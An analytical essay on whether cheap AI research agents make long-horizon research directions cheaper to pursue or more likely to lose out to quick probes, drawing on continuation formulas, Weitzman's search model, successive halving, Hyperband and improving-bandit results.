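# Does Abundant AI Research Labor Make Long-Horizon Research Bets Cheaper or Rarer?

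## What is a long-horizon research bet, and what could abundant AI labor change?

A long-horizon research bet is a research direction that its backers expect to need sustained investment before it gives clear evidence of success. Most research gives that evidence sooner. A chemist who swaps one catalyst for another, for example, usually knows within days whether the yield went up. But some directions go for years without a result that would persuade an outsider, and somebody has to keep funding them, often while neighboring projects are producing plenty of results.

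AI research agents now do some of this work. These are programs, built on large language models, that read papers, propose ideas, write code and run experiments with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents at the AI company Anthropic that spent a total of 800 hours on one AI safety problem. They cost about $22 per agent-hour, including computing, and beat the score that two of the human authors had reached in a week of tuning older methods. If research labor (the thinking, coding, reading and writing that research needs) becomes that cheap across many fields, research managers could afford to keep many more slow directions going. They could also spend their whole budgets on quick experiments instead.

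We can plot a research bet as a curve, with the money spent so far on the horizontal axis and the strength of the evidence that the direction works on the vertical axis. The curve for the catalyst swap climbs almost at once, but the curve for a long-horizon bet stays flat for a long stretch and then either climbs steeply or never does. The flat stretch matters more here than the total cost, so a huge project with encouraging numbers every month is not a long-horizon bet in this sense.

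Managers often decide whether to enter the flat stretch by running a probe, a short experiment that uses few resources and helps them judge whether a direction deserves more investment. A probe is useful when the early part of the curve helps predict the late part, but for long-horizon bets it often helps very little.

### Four ways to be long

The flat stretch can have different causes, and cheap labor helps with some more than others. The examples below are invented.

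Some bets are long because they take an enormous amount of work. Suppose a team wants to rewrite a branch of geometry so that a computer can check every proof. This takes 60,000 hours of careful writing and a few ordinary laptops, and it produces nothing of interest to other mathematicians until most of the definitions are in place. Thirty people could do it in a year, or three people in a decade. If agents cost $22 an hour and we generously assume that an agent-hour is worth a human hour, the project would cost about $1.3 million, and hundreds of agents could work on different chapters at once.

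Other bets need little labor but a lot of experiment compute, the computing power used to run experiments. For example, two engineers have a new training method that they suspect helps only in very large language models. They write the code in a week. On a small model the method does slightly worse than the standard one, and testing it on a very large model would cost $40 million. Adding more engineers would not lower that cost. The AI researchers interviewed by the research organization Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiment compute to hold back progress even with abundant AI labor. They also thought that AI labor could get more out of the same compute, for example by designing better experiments or running them at smaller scale. Smaller runs would not help these two engineers, because they suspect the benefit appears only at large scale.

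Other bets take little work, but their results arrive slowly. Suppose a forester plants six mixtures of trees on a hillside to find out which holds the soil best over twenty years. Planting takes a month and measuring takes an afternoon each spring, so extra workers would have nothing to do. AI research has milder versions of this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that benchmarks leave out real-world bottlenecks, including the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic improvement made a model better.

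A bet can also be long because its steps must follow one another. For example, a laboratory breeding an enzyme to survive boiling acid might expect to need eighty rounds of two weeks each, with every round starting from the best variant of the one before. That comes to about three years, although no single wait is longer than two weeks. Ten times the staff could test more variants per round, which might save some rounds, but the remaining rounds would still have to run in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues that no number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements have to go through several rounds of design and testing. He notes that training runs have the same "serial depth". Adding staff alone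 can't shorten the chain, but better technology, such as faster chips or an accurate simulator, can.

Real projects mix these. The geometry team may find that chapter nine depends on a choice in chapter two, and then part of its 60,000 hours of work has to be done in sequence.

### Premature abandonment

Every so often someone has to decide whether to keep paying. The continuation cost is what it costs to keep a direction going for one more period, say a year. Money already spent doesn't enter into it, since stopping won't bring it back. Suppose a direction needs T more years at a cost of c per year, and has a probability p of ending in something worth V. Continuing then makes sense, roughly, when

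pV > cT

The rule is rough because it leaves out interest and the option to stop halfway if there is bad news. That option makes continuing somewhat more attractive than the rule implies.

Premature abandonment means dropping a research direction when continuing would have produced results worth the additional resources. Otherwise, dropping it is sensible. The two cases are very hard to tell apart in practice, because dropping a direction prevents anyone from seeing what continuing would have produced.

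Suppose a funder has 100 research directions that look equally promising. Ten would succeed if someone saw them through, and each success is worth $30 million. Every direction needs four more years at $1 million a year. Continuing all of them would cost $400 million and return $300 million, so the funder abandons them all. That is the right decision given what the funder knows, but ten of those directions are abandoned prematurely. If continuing cost half as much, the total would be $200 million for the same $300 million return, and the funder should continue all 100. Lower costs can therefore prevent premature abandonment without anyone's judgment improving, but the funder also pays for ninety directions that will fail.

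The funder can't tell good directions from bad ones during the flat stretch because both mostly produce nothing. Suppose a good direction has a one-in-five chance of showing some early sign by the first review, and a bad one never shows any. If a direction has shown nothing by then, the chance that it is good falls only from 10% to about 8%. The funder has learned almost nothing, though the lack of results probably feels conclusive.

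*What I've been thinking about this weekend*, an April 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares two searches for unseen planets. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, so Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet and worked out its position. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury strayed too, so astronomers inferred another planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Because the reasoning was the same in both cases, a patron who had to fund one search and cancel the other would have had little basis for choosing.

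The evidence for an idea can even get worse before the idea is vindicated. In 1815 Prout proposed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's was measured at 35.5, and more careful measurement gave 35.46. Almost a century passed before chemists understood that they had been weighing a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element with different masses. Stories like this make stubbornness look better than it is, because presumably many people held on just as hard to wrong ideas, and their stories are rarely retold.

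Machine learning has its own version of the problem because, as the essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues, the outcomes that show which ideas were good are few and come long after someone had the idea. Wen and colleagues used small models to keep their agents' experiments fast, and research directions involving reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) mostly failed. They think the same directions might work on more capable models, but a manager with only the small-model results would have dropped them.

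Sometimes an idea fails simply because of a bad setting. Wen and colleagues warn that a search procedure that ranks ideas only by score may discard a whole direction after one training run becomes numerically unstable, even though an agent that read the logs could have fixed the setting and tried again. They base this on development logs, not a controlled comparison, but here extra labor would directly prevent researchers from abandoning an idea too early.

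### What a continuing project uses up

Another year of a project takes research labor, experiment compute, calendar time, the patience of whoever controls the budget, and evaluation (the money, time and expert attention spent judging whether the research is working). AI agents supply the labor, but running them takes additional computing power, called inference compute, which also costs money.

AI agents supply none of the experiment compute, though they may waste less of it. The evidence on evaluation is mixed. Wen and colleagues chose a problem that came with an automatic score, which is a large part of why agents could work on it for days unattended, and they conclude that the bottleneck in AI safety research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Scientists in other fields describe something similar. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than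 600 of them in *AI in Science*. Respondents credited AI with saving them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output. Cheap labor had evidently produced ideas faster than the rest of the research process could handle them.

Agents shorten calendar time only where labor was taking up the time. Because they can work through the night and in parallel, they would greatly shorten the geometry project, but they wouldn't speed up the trees. They also don't make a budget-holder more patient, though they might help by writing more persuasive progress reports.

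### Two opposing arguments

The case for optimism is that human scientists avoid long-horizon bets mainly because of the risk to their careers, which AI agents don't face. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* puts the success rate for grants at UKRI, Britain's public research funder, at around 19%, and describes researchers who can't spend years on uncertain ideas because they get one shot at proving a program worthwhile before a tenure review. *Free the PhD*, by pracheeac, adds that people get tired and risk-averse, and crowd into fashionable problems because their careers depend on it. Agents' work is also easier to pause. When a human group loses its funding, the people scatter and much of what they knew is lost, whereas agents record every dead end by default, as Wen and colleagues point out, so a later team could resume the work from the logs. On this view, the cost of continuing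 a labor-heavy direction falls close to zero, and nobody has much reason to end it.

Patel's April essay argues that science needs people who cling to a hypothesis unreasonably long, and that a society of AI scientists would need individual agents with the same obstinacy. A reader replied that AI could have the advantage here. Humans drop outlandish theories early, the reader argued, because there are too few able people to pursue each one, while AIs in a data center could develop even unlikely theories until only a measurement was missing, then queue them for testing. By November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, credited current systems with "incredible persistence", although the evidence there comes from well-scoped problems. Agents might also help without working on long bets themselves, since Wen and colleagues expect that handing over well-specified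 problems will free human researchers for vaguer and riskier ones.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) takes the argument furthest. Nesov thinks it is reasonable to work now on directions that humans alone would need decades to make practical, because even a very incomplete research agenda could serve as a prompt for capable AI researchers later. Nikola Jurkovic objected in the comments that this only works if the people in charge of those AI researchers choose the direction, so an agenda that AI companies' leaders don't respect would probably not be pursued. Another commenter, johnswentworth, replied that outsiders can rent nearly the best models and pursue whatever they like. That seems right for bets that need only labor, but it is much less convincing for bets like the engineers' $40 million training run.

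Jurkovic's worry leads to the pessimistic argument, which is about the results those leaders will see when they choose. Cheap labor multiplies the number of quick probes, while compute, expert attention and patience grow more slowly. Suppose each probe has a 5% chance of a striking early result. The chance that at least one looks striking is about 40% with ten probes and over 99% with a hundred, even if every striking result is a fluke. At every review, a slow direction that once competed with other slow directions now has to compete with the best of a hundred fast ones, and it can lose even if nobody is foolish or short-sighted.

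Several writers have argued parts of this. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) starts from the economic theory that rewards for measurable work draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. It argues that exploratory research is especially exposed because its importance is hard to establish early, and that automation lets researchers adapt to such rewards faster. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the tools themselves create the pressure, because AI systems optimize numerical signals and so push projects toward questions that have a numerical measure. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, drawing on Carlsmith, ranks research with clear quantitative metrics as the easiest to automate.

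Hao, Xu, Li and Evans analyzed more than 40 million natural science papers from four decades. Scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and became research leaders nearly a year and a half sooner, according to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*. For science as a whole, the same study found that the range of topics shrank by 4.63% and interaction between scientists fell by 22%, according to *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026) in the Chinese outlet Huxiu. These results fit the pessimistic argument but don't establish it, because most of those four decades came before AI research agents existed, and a narrower range of topics is not the same as fewer long projects.

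The agents at Anthropic showed a similar narrowing on a small scale. When Wen and colleagues gave nine parallel agents no particular directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Assigning each agent a different starting direction kept the approaches varied and produced better scores. At least in that experiment, the narrowing came from how people had set the agents to work, and it was easy to prevent.

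The two arguments are compatible. The optimists are probably right that the labor part of c in the formula above will fall. The pessimists are concerned with everything else a project uses, and with the value each hour of compute or expert attention could produce on another project (its shadow price). If the shadow price rises faster than the cost of labor falls, a slow research direction can become cheaper to staff and still lose its funding.

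## When does cheaper labor favor long projects?

It makes sense for a manager to continue a project only if doing so is better than stopping and better than anything else the same people, chips and money could be doing. The rule pV > cT covers the comparison with stopping, once the manager discounts the payoff for the wait. The discount is large for slow projects. At 5% a year, a payoff of 100 that arrives in twenty years is worth about 38 today.

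Cheaper labor helps with the first comparison because it lowers the remaining cost without changing the payoff. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, the machine learning researcher Raffel (2026) describes an AI model that wrote, debugged and launched a set of experiments in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar, work that would have taken him or a student a day or two. He argues that researchers who have put a year into a project understandably try to publish whatever it produced, and that cheap agents could free them to wait for a bigger result. But he expects agents to explore more ideas in parallel only if compute is available, and the supply of compute decides the second comparison.

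### What happens when labor becomes free

Suppose a lab has a fixed budget, and a unit of labor and a unit of compute each cost 1. A quick project uses 1 unit of labor and 1 of compute and is worth 3. A long project uses 30 units of labor and 10 of compute and is worth 60. These values account for the chance of failure and the wait. The quick project costs 2 and the long one costs 40, so each returns 1.5 times its cost, and the lab's manager has no reason to prefer either.

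If labor becomes free while the amount of compute stays fixed, compute is the only thing left to ration, so the manager should compare projects by value per unit of compute. The quick project returns 3 per unit and the long one returns 6.

Whether free labor favors a long project depends on how the project's cost is split between labor and compute. Suppose the long project instead uses 10 of labor and 30 of compute. It still costs 40 at the old prices and is still worth 60, but with free labor it returns only 2 per unit of compute, which is less than the quick project returns.

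| Project | Labor | Compute | Value | Value per unit spent, labor at 1 | Value per unit of compute, labor free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Long, mostly labor | 30 | 10 | 60 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Long, mostly compute | 10 | 30 | 60 | 1.5 | 2 |

Cheap labor favors labor-intensive projects, whatever their length. Free labor multiplies a project's return by 1/(1 − s), where s is labor's original share of its cost. Labor was half the cost of the quick project, so its return doubles. It was three quarters of the cost of the labor-heavy project, whose return quadruples, and a quarter of the cost of the compute-heavy one, whose return rises by only a third. Length doesn't appear in the formula, so a quick project that used 3 of labor and 1 of compute and was worth 6 would do as well as the labor-heavy long one. The geometry project, with its 60,000 hours of writing, gains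 a great deal, while the two engineers with their $40 million training run gain almost nothing.

The compute-heavy project loses to the quick projects even though it has become cheaper. Its cost fell from 40 to 30, so it beats stopping by a wider margin than before. But its 30 units of compute could instead run thirty quick projects, which together are worth 90, while the long project is worth only 60. Although chips still cost 1 per unit of compute, the shadow price of compute, its value in the best other use, rose from 1.5 to 3 because labor costs disappeared for all the quick projects at the same time.

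We can write the second comparison as a formula. If a project has an expected, discounted payoff D and still needs L units of labor and K units of compute, the manager should continue when

D ≥ aL + bK

where a and b are the shadow prices of labor and compute. Cheap labor lowers a and usually raises b. If the laboratory had enough labor-heavy long projects to absorb all its compute, b would rise to 6, and the quick projects would have to go as well.

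AI agents run on chips too, so their labor isn't free. If a unit of agent labor takes a tenth of a unit of compute, the three projects return about 2.7, 4.6 and 1.9, and their ranking doesn't change. If it took a whole unit, all three would return 1.5, as they did without agents. The example also assumes that labor can't replace compute. Compute-heavy projects would return more than this wherever agents could run the same test on fewer chips.

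Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two long projects a typical bet at an AI company resembles. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), most of them economists, list the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI agents as one of the biggest unknowns that the companies could resolve. They say that AI laboratories often use a large part of their compute for experiments, and warn that experiments could become the bottleneck if better AI and more experiment compute are each of little use without the other.

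The scarce input can be expert attention rather than compute. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months, so an extra hour of their attention would now be very valuable. Whether this favors long projects depends on how often an expert has to check them. If the quick project and the long one each need one day of review at the end, the long one returns 60 per day of review and the quick one returns 3. If the long one instead needs a day of review every month for four years, its return falls to 1.25 per day, below that of the quick project.

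### When quick wins run out

Quick projects won't all be worth 3, because people tend to do the best ones first. Suppose their value falls gradually, so that after 200 of them the next is worth only 2. The compute-heavy long project is then as good a use of compute as another quick one. A laboratory with 350 units of compute should therefore run about 200 quick projects and then five of the long ones, while a laboratory with 150 units should never start a long one.

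Diminishing returns therefore make long projects worthwhile again, but only for a laboratory with enough compute to finish the best quick projects first. At the old prices, the long project tied with the best quick one, so it would have become the better choice after the laboratory finished a single quick project. With free labor, the laboratory has to finish 200 quick projects first. If 200 more of these appear every year and the laboratory has only 200 units of compute a year, it never gets to the long project.

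*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 open conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. Bloom picked the conjectures for interest and difficulty. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, in a run that cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Further attempts, some with bigger budgets, brought the total to five solutions and the total cost to more than $220,000, so the next three solutions cost nearly $70,000 each. On 56 of the other conjectures, 172 attempts produced no solutions.

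The real decline was probably less steep than that, because part of the extra money went on solving the same conjectures again. One of the three later solutions had also turned up in the first run, where it didn't count because it cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more yields more solutions, which is true, but the number of solutions per dollar seems to fall.

Bloom would apparently welcome the quick wins running out. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he built his website of Erdős problems partly hoping that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult, interesting ones. Plenty of those remain. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in his lecture slides *Math 2.0* (2026) that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing.

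But better models also bring new quick wins. With the same budget of $300 per problem, the four other models in Adamczewski and Bloom's test solved none of the 68. A conjecture that was out of reach for one model cost $218 to solve with the next. If that keeps happening, a laboratory could spend its compute on quick wins for years without the returns falling far enough to favor long projects.

Quick wins may also use up the promising open problems that long projects need. In a series of posts, Tao (2026) warned that people are using up good open problems in a way that can't be renewed. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but solving one rarely teaches mathematicians anything. He compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water beside an ocean. Tao argues that promising problems are now the scarce resource, and that AI can solve one before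 the research project around it has had time to develop. In my example, the long projects wait until the quick ones are done, but if Tao is right, some of them will be less valuable by then.

### Which project should come first?

Each project so far had a single known value, but in practice nobody knows the value in advance. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) treats research projects as closed boxes. The searcher pays to open a box, waits, and learns what is inside. When the search ends, the searcher keeps only the best thing found.

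His example has two ways of making the same product more cheaply. Alpha costs 15 to research, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. Researching alpha alone is worth 55.5 and researching omega alone is worth 19.7, but a plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for one that starts with alpha. Starting with omega is worth more because alpha then has to be researched only if omega fails, while a plan that starts with alpha always pays for it.

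Weitzman's general rule gives each project a reservation price, which is the guaranteed payoff that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to try the project. The reservation price z solves

c = β E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z

where c is the cost of the research, x is the uncertain reward, and β is the value today of 1 received when the research ends. The searcher tries the project with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the best result in hand beats the reservation price of everything left. For omega the formula gives 58.0 and for alpha 55.8.

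We can use this formula to see what happens when labor becomes free. If labor was the whole cost of both projects, omega's reservation price rises to 117 and alpha's to 83, so the slow, risky project's lead grows. If alpha's cost was labor but omega's was compute, alpha still rises to 83 but omega stays at 58, so alpha should now go first. And if omega costs nothing but takes ten periods instead of two, its reservation price falls from 58 to 27, so free labor doesn't make up for the longer wait.

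When all projects aim at the same prize R and delay doesn't matter, a project's reservation price is R − c/p, where c is its cost and p is its chance of success. Cutting the cost by 10 raises the reservation price by 20 for a project with a 50% chance of success and by 100 for one with a 10% chance. The same saving on labor raises the reservation price most for projects that are unlikely to succeed, as many long-horizon bets are.

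Several of Weitzman's assumptions fail for a laboratory full of AI agents, as he acknowledged for most of them. His searcher opens one box at a time, whereas agents can work on many projects at once. His searcher can also open as many boxes as seem worth the fee. He points out that his rule fails if the number of boxes is limited, and that alpha is the better choice if the searcher can try only one project. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute has such a limit, which weakens the case for starting with omega.

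The assumption that only the best result counts also fails, because a laboratory can use twenty modest improvements at once. It therefore gains less from a project whose main appeal is that it might end the search. Weitzman notes that it can be better to start with a cheap, safe project if it produces benefits while the search continues, and quick projects often do.

He also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, which is rarely true of neighboring research directions. This failure may matter less, because Adam (1999) showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* that simple reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of ways a searcher might learn along the way.

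### Paying for a project in stages

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, study a project that passes through stages in a fixed order and pays out only at the end. The manager learns a little more about the eventual payoff at each stage and, unlike Weitzman's searcher, can abandon the project at any time before it is finished.

Let C be the expected remaining cost, μ the payoff that the manager currently expects, and σ the standard deviation of that payoff, a measure of how uncertain it is. If the payoff follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and σ shrinks in proportion to C, the manager should continue when

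C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over all the cases in which Y is at least μ. With hardly any uncertainty it comes to about μ, and the rule reduces to the familiar one that the payoff should exceed the cost.

When uncertainty is high, a project can be worth continuing even if its expected payoff is well below its remaining cost. If the remaining cost and σ are both 100, the manager should continue as long as the expected payoff is above about 30, because most of the 100 will be spent only if the news improves. Once σ is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost, it is worth continuing for a while even with an expected payoff of zero.

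Cheap labor can lower the cutoff by more than the amount it saves. Suppose it halves the remaining cost to 50 and leaves σ at 100. The cutoff then falls by more than 80, from about 30 to about −52. (A negative payoff means a result worse than what people already use, and the manager would stop before finishing such a project.) Roberts and Weitzman even find cases, with high uncertainty and prospects close to the cutoff, where a longer, more roundabout project is worth more than a shorter one because it gives the manager more chances to learn before all the money is spent.

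They also let the manager choose the order of the stages. The best order starts with the stages that remove the most uncertainty per dollar. When labor gets cheap, stages such as reading, deriving predictions and writing simulations move earlier, and the expensive experiment moves later. The two engineers could have agents investigate why their training method should help only in large models, and pay for the $40 million run only if the explanation held up.

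The generous result depends on information arriving steadily, but long-horizon bets have a period in which very little arrives. Roberts and Weitzman consider projects in which uncertainty shrinks more slowly than the remaining cost. At the start of a very long project of this kind, the expected payoff has to be close to the entire remaining cost to justify going ahead, because the right to stop early isn't worth much if the money runs out before the information arrives. This requirement becomes lenient near the end of the project.

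Other assumptions also fail. Roberts and Weitzman analyze a single project in isolation, so they leave out the second comparison, with other uses of the same compute. They don't discount the payoff. Their main model also rules out sudden breakthroughs, so it wouldn't fit a case like Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights, which the discovery of isotopes rescued. They also assume that a project is worth nothing once it stops.

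### Keeping a direction dormant

Cheap labor may change that last assumption the most, because a manager can leave a research direction dormant instead of ending it. Nobody actively develops a dormant direction, but somebody keeps it in a condition where work could resume and occasionally checks whether anything has changed.

Suppose a dormant research direction has a 2% chance each year of becoming worth 1,000, perhaps because somebody invents a missing tool. Keeping it available is then worth an average of 20 a year. If upkeep costs 50 a year, which might pay for a small part of a research group, the manager should drop it. If agents can do the upkeep for 0.5 a year, the manager should keep it, and at a 5% discount rate the option to do so is worth roughly 280 today. The 50 that would have maintained one direction at a loss can now maintain a hundred, and each year an average of two of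 them will become worth 1,000.

The 1,000 must be the value left after subtracting the cost of revival, with compute counted at its shadow price. If reviving the direction takes 300 units of compute at a shadow price of 3, the cost is 900, which leaves 100 and makes the option worth 2 a year. That still justifies upkeep of 0.5 but no longer justifies upkeep of 5.

Reading is probably the cheapest kind of upkeep. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that the published literature already contained significant partial progress on ten Erdős problems listed as open. A team led by Google DeepMind later used the company's Gemini model to go through 700 such problems. According to Quanta Magazine, it solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more, which the people keeping the list hadn't known about.

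Upkeep also includes occasional retests, in which agents try the same problem again with better tools. Quanta Magazine also describes a second DeepMind team whose agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine were formal statements covering seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In their own test, GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture dating from 1931. People rarely volunteer for this sort of checking. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao calls searching long lists of problems for easy ones tedious and thankless, and says that current models are very good at it.

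Agents could also help maintain a paused project through theoretical work, such as working out what else would have to be true if the idea were right, or looking for a smaller experiment that would settle the question. They could also keep old code running on new machines. Some of this work makes the project cheaper to revive later, which increases the value of the option to resume it as well as preserving that option.

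Retests in mathematics are unusually cheap because they consist almost entirely of agent labor and a computer can check the result. Retesting the research directions that failed on small models in Wen and colleagues' experiments would be more expensive. Agents could rerun the saved code whenever a more capable model came out, and their labor would cost almost nothing, but each rerun would need more compute than the last. A manager could probably afford to retest only a few of these directions each year and would have to choose which.

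## Can more parallel probes leave slow directions with less?

Cheap labor also increases the number of research directions that need compute. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 GPU-days for experiments this quarter, where a GPU-day is one AI chip running for one day. Its researchers used to bring 64 proposals to the quarterly review, because working out an idea and writing the code to test it took weeks. With AI agents, they bring 1,024. The laboratory has the same number of chips, so the average proposal now gets 1 GPU-day of testing instead of 16.

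If good ideas look good within an hour, testing 1,024 ideas briefly will probably turn up a better one than testing 64 thoroughly. But a brief test can't distinguish a slow direction from a bad one. How much this hurts slow directions depends on how the laboratory divides its testing, and it probably won't test every idea equally. A more natural plan is to test every idea a little, drop the weakest and test the rest more.

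### Successive halving

Successive halving is a precise version of this plan from computer science. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) uses it to choose hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training a machine learning model. The procedure divides the compute budget equally between rounds, and divides each round's share equally among the remaining options. After each round it drops the worse half, so each survivor gets twice as much compute in the next round. This continues until one option is left, which takes log₂ n rounds (rounded up) for n options.

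With 64 directions, the budget is split into 6 rounds of about 171 GPU-days, and each direction gets about 2.7 GPU-days in the first round. With 1,024 directions, it is split into 10 rounds of about 102 GPU-days, and each direction gets 0.1 GPU-days in the first round, or less than two and a half hours on one GPU.

| Round | Directions tested (64 at start) | GPU-days each so far | Directions tested (1,024 at start) | GPU-days each so far |
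|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2.7 | 1,024 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 32 | 8.0 | 512 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 18.7 | 256 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 40.0 | 128 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 82.7 | 64 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 168.0 | 32 | 6.3 |

Suppose one direction is excellent but shows no promising results until it has received 2 GPU-days. In the smaller contest, it reaches that point before the first cut, so the laboratory can recognize it. In the larger contest, it must survive four cuts first. If no other direction shows early promise either, it has a 1 in 16 chance of surviving them by luck. If just 64 of the 1,024 directions show early promise, they fill every place in the fifth round and no slow direction reaches it.

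The first test shrinks faster than the number of directions grows, because adding directions also adds rounds that the budget must cover. Giving each of 1,024 directions the same 2.7 GPU-days at the start would take about 27 times the budget for only 16 times as many directions.

Jamieson and Talwalkar prove a general result of this kind. Let τᵢ be the amount of testing after which every option's current score is close enough to its final score to separate the best option from the i-th best. Successive halving is then sure to find the best option if the budget is larger than

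2⌈log₂ n⌉ × max i(1 + τᵢ)

where the maximum runs over all the options except the best, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If every comparison takes equally long, the required budget is proportional to n log₂ n and to 1 + τ, so more directions and slower directions both raise it, and the two effects multiply. The result gives a budget that is large enough, and a smaller one may sometimes do. In practice nobody knows τ in advance. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without knowing how fast scores settle, a tester can never rule out that a poor-looking option is the best one.

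Early cuts can make the laboratory miss a slow direction, but so can having too many directions. With 256 directions, successive halving would start each one with half a GPU-day, and the laboratory probably wouldn't recognize the slow one. Dividing the compute equally would give each direction 4 GPU-days, which is enough to recognize it. But with 1,024 directions, even an equal division gives each only 1 GPU-day, so dropping the early cuts would no longer help.

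On tuning problems, Jamieson and Talwalkar typically used the method to reach comparable accuracy about ten times faster than with standard approaches. This is good evidence that it works for hyperparameters, whose effects often show early in training, but little evidence that it works for research directions chosen partly because their effects show late.

In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) recommend testing many options briefly when quality shows early, and a few options for longer when it shows late. Because the tester usually doesn't know which case applies, their algorithm runs several contests with roughly equal budgets. With the default settings and at most 81 units of compute per option, it runs five. The first starts 81 options on 1 unit each, and the next three start 34 options on 3 units, 15 on 9 and 8 on 27. The last gives 5 options the full 81 units with no early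 cuts.

Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular alternatives on a range of tuning problems, even though it uses a fifth of its compute on a contest that never stops any option early. It is better for slow options than plain successive halving, but not by much. An option that shows nothing before 20 units is sure to get a fair test only in the last two contests. Those use about two-fifths of the compute and include 13 of the 143 options, chosen at random.

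### Options that improve with use

Successive halving is meant to find the best final result. The related improving bandits problem also counts the rewards along the way. A player has T turns and k options, and an option's reward grows the more often the player chooses it. Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, give choosing a research area as one example and compare the player's total reward with the total from choosing the best option on every turn.

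They show that in the worst case no strategy can expect more than 3/√k of that ideal reward. That limit is 37.5% with 64 options and about 9% with 1,024. In their hard case, all the options improve at the same rate for the first T/√k turns spent on each, and then all but one stop improving. The player has time to take only about √k options that far, so the chance of finding the good one is about 1 in √k. With 1,024 turns and 64 options, the player can take 8 options that far and has a 1 in 8 chance. With 1,024 options, the chance is 1 in 32.

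Blum and Ravichandran also give a strategy that comes close to this limit. The player picks an option at random and stays with it as long as its reward after t turns is at least mt/T, where m is roughly the best option's reward at the end. When the reward falls below that line, the player moves to another random option and never returns. This achieves a fixed fraction of 1/√k of the ideal reward if the player knows m. If the player has to estimate m first, the guarantee is worse by a factor that grows with log k.

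The strategy works because it never drops the best option. This depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each turn adds no more than the one before. A curve with diminishing returns lies on or above the straight line from zero to its final value. The flat stretch of a long-horizon bet lies below that line, so the player would drop the bet almost immediately.

Blum and Ravichandran assume diminishing returns because hardly any guarantee is possible without them. In their example, one option gives no reward until the player has spent half of all the turns on it, and 1 per turn after that, while the others never give any. By the time the player can tell whether an option is the good one, it is too late to start on another, so the player can do no better than to pick one and stay with it. With k options, this gives an expected 1/k of the ideal reward, which is 1.6% for 64 options and 0.1%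 for 1,024. Going from 64 to 1,024 therefore cuts the expected reward sixteenfold, whereas with diminishing returns the guarantee falls only about fourfold.

In *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2025) don't assume diminishing returns, but their guarantees depend on how many turns the best option needs before its average reward exceeds what any other option would average over the whole period. This can take a long time. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing for 400 turns and then 1 per turn. Over 1,024 turns the slow option is better, with an average of 0.61, but its average doesn't pass 0.5 until just after turn 800.

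All of these results are for worst cases, and real research directions are presumably easier. Someone may have a good reason to expect a direction to produce results late, as the two engineers did with their training method, but none of these strategies can use such a reason.

### Reserving a share for slow directions

A laboratory could set aside part of its compute for directions it exempts from the early cuts. Ten percent of 1,024 GPU-days is about 102, which would give 16 directions 6.4 GPU-days each. That is more than three times what the slow direction in the example needs before it shows any results.

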